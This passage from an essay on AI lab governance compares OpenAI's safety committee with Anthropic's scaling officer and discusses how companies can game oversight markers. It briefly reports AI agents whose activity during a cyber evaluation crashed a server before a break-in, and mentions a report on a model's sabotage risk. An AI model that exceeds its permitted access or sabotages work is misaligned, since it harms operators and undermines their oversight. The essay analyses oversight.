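An assessor could also test the committee by arranging with its chair to submit a launch file containing a serious planted fault. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using fake images of weapons. If the committee approved the file, it would be hard to argue that the members had read it properly. Rejecting it would show that they pay attention, but not that they would stand up to a chief executive with a real launch date.

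### Two bodies measured against the list

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have the strongest formal power over releases at their companies, apart from the chief executives and boards. The table shows where each stands on each marker, based on public sources.

| Marker | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's officer |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | Known: two formal requests for delay. Unknown: which models, when and why | Unknown: whether the officer has ever refused a plan |
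| Power to stop work | Known: can halt a release. Unknown: the contract's wording and scope | Known: approves plans jointly with the chief executive. Unknown: what happens if they disagree |
| Review dates | Unknown | Unknown |
| Staff and budget | Unknown: critics found no sign of dedicated staff | Unknown: the officer oversees resources, but there are no public figures |
| Reporting line | Known: only the chair is independent of the company's board | Known: a member of staff. Unknown: who can remove the officer |
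| Exceptions | Unknown | Known: four lapses published in 2024, and a promise to report noteworthy deviations |
| Who rewrites the rule | Known: the Foundation's board, after notifying California | Known: the officer and chief executive propose, and the board approves. Disputed: whether the 2026 rewrite broke a promise |
| Outside verification | Unknown: whether the new assessors report to the committee | Known: a yearly review of procedure only |
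| Consequences | Disputed: California alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies | Known: a promise of corrective action. Unknown: any actual case |
| Disclosure | Unknown: what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in | Known: the board gets quarterly updates on reported breaches. Unknown: their number |

The best evidence that the committee's oversight is substantive is sworn testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, at the Musk trial in May 2026. Kolter said there were two times "where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for information had led to delays on many other occasions. He also testified that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which is critical of OpenAI, considered this enough to rate the company compliant with the committee's right to require safety measures.

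The testimony deserves less weight than the documented costly halt in the invented example, because nobody outside the company knows how long the delays were or what they cost. The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it asked only for delays they could easily accept. Kolter also had an obvious interest in presenting the committee as effective, though lying under oath to do so would have been a large risk.

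The events before the Hugging Face break-in fit less well with a strong committee. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, after a repair. It is not public whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. The committee's oversight could be substantive for releases but ceremonial for testing, where its part-time members depend on managers for information.

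Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. That description is odd because the nonprofit's committee can halt a release, though Taylor was answering a question about safety research and may not have had the committee in mind.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has many published duties but no known refusals. The four lapses from 2024 are good evidence that somebody was checking compliance. But they come from the policy's first year, before Jared Kaplan became the officer, and they do not show that the officer can stop a launch.

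In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Keeping that promise took effort, and the company could have quietly dropped it.

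Two weeks later, Anthropic's new policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one. In July, Anthropic revised the new threshold again. A model would not cross it if overall AI progress stayed at a constant speed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a sensible thing to look for. But the officer helps propose such changes and then helps decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. When a company moves a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders have little way of telling whether the reason is better science or convenience. Having someone independent judge that question would be a stronger sign of substantive governance than giving the officer any further duty.

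### How markers wear out

Markers become weaker evidence once companies know that others grade them on those markers. In the earlier example, the invented probabilities of a documented costly halt were 0.30 for substantive companies and 0.05 for ceremonial ones. If investors began to reward halts, substantive companies would document theirs more carefully, and 60 percent might have one. Ceremonial companies would also learn to produce halts, perhaps by building two spare weeks into a schedule and then announcing a two-week safety pause. If half of them did so, the likelihood ratio would fall from 6 to 1.2, and a halt would be little better evidence than a charter. Written safety frameworks can have the same problem when ratings reward the text.

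Grading can also discourage good practice. Athanasopoulou and colleagues found that the companies with the most effective social programs experimented and adapted, which outsiders find harder to evaluate than consistency. An AI developer that kept changing its tests as it learned would have a messier record than one that ran the same outdated test every quarter. A grader who rewarded tidy records would discourage developers from updating their tests.

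Assessors can slow the decay of these signs by choosing which decisions to examine after the company has made them. Suppose a company has made 40 release and training decisions and prepared spotless files for ten of them. The company would choose three of those ten for inspection, but an assessor who picked three of the 40 at random would have only about a 1 percent chance of getting three spotless files. The assessor would need to see the messages and drafts behind each decision as well as the final file. Even then, a company with enough warning could still tidy the records for all 40.

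A company that may be fined is entitled to know the rule in advance, but investigations can be less predictable. Regulators could publish the duties they enforce and let assessors choose which company decisions to examine. Assessors would also have to keep changing their questions, because former assessors and compliance consultants will sell the old ones to companies.
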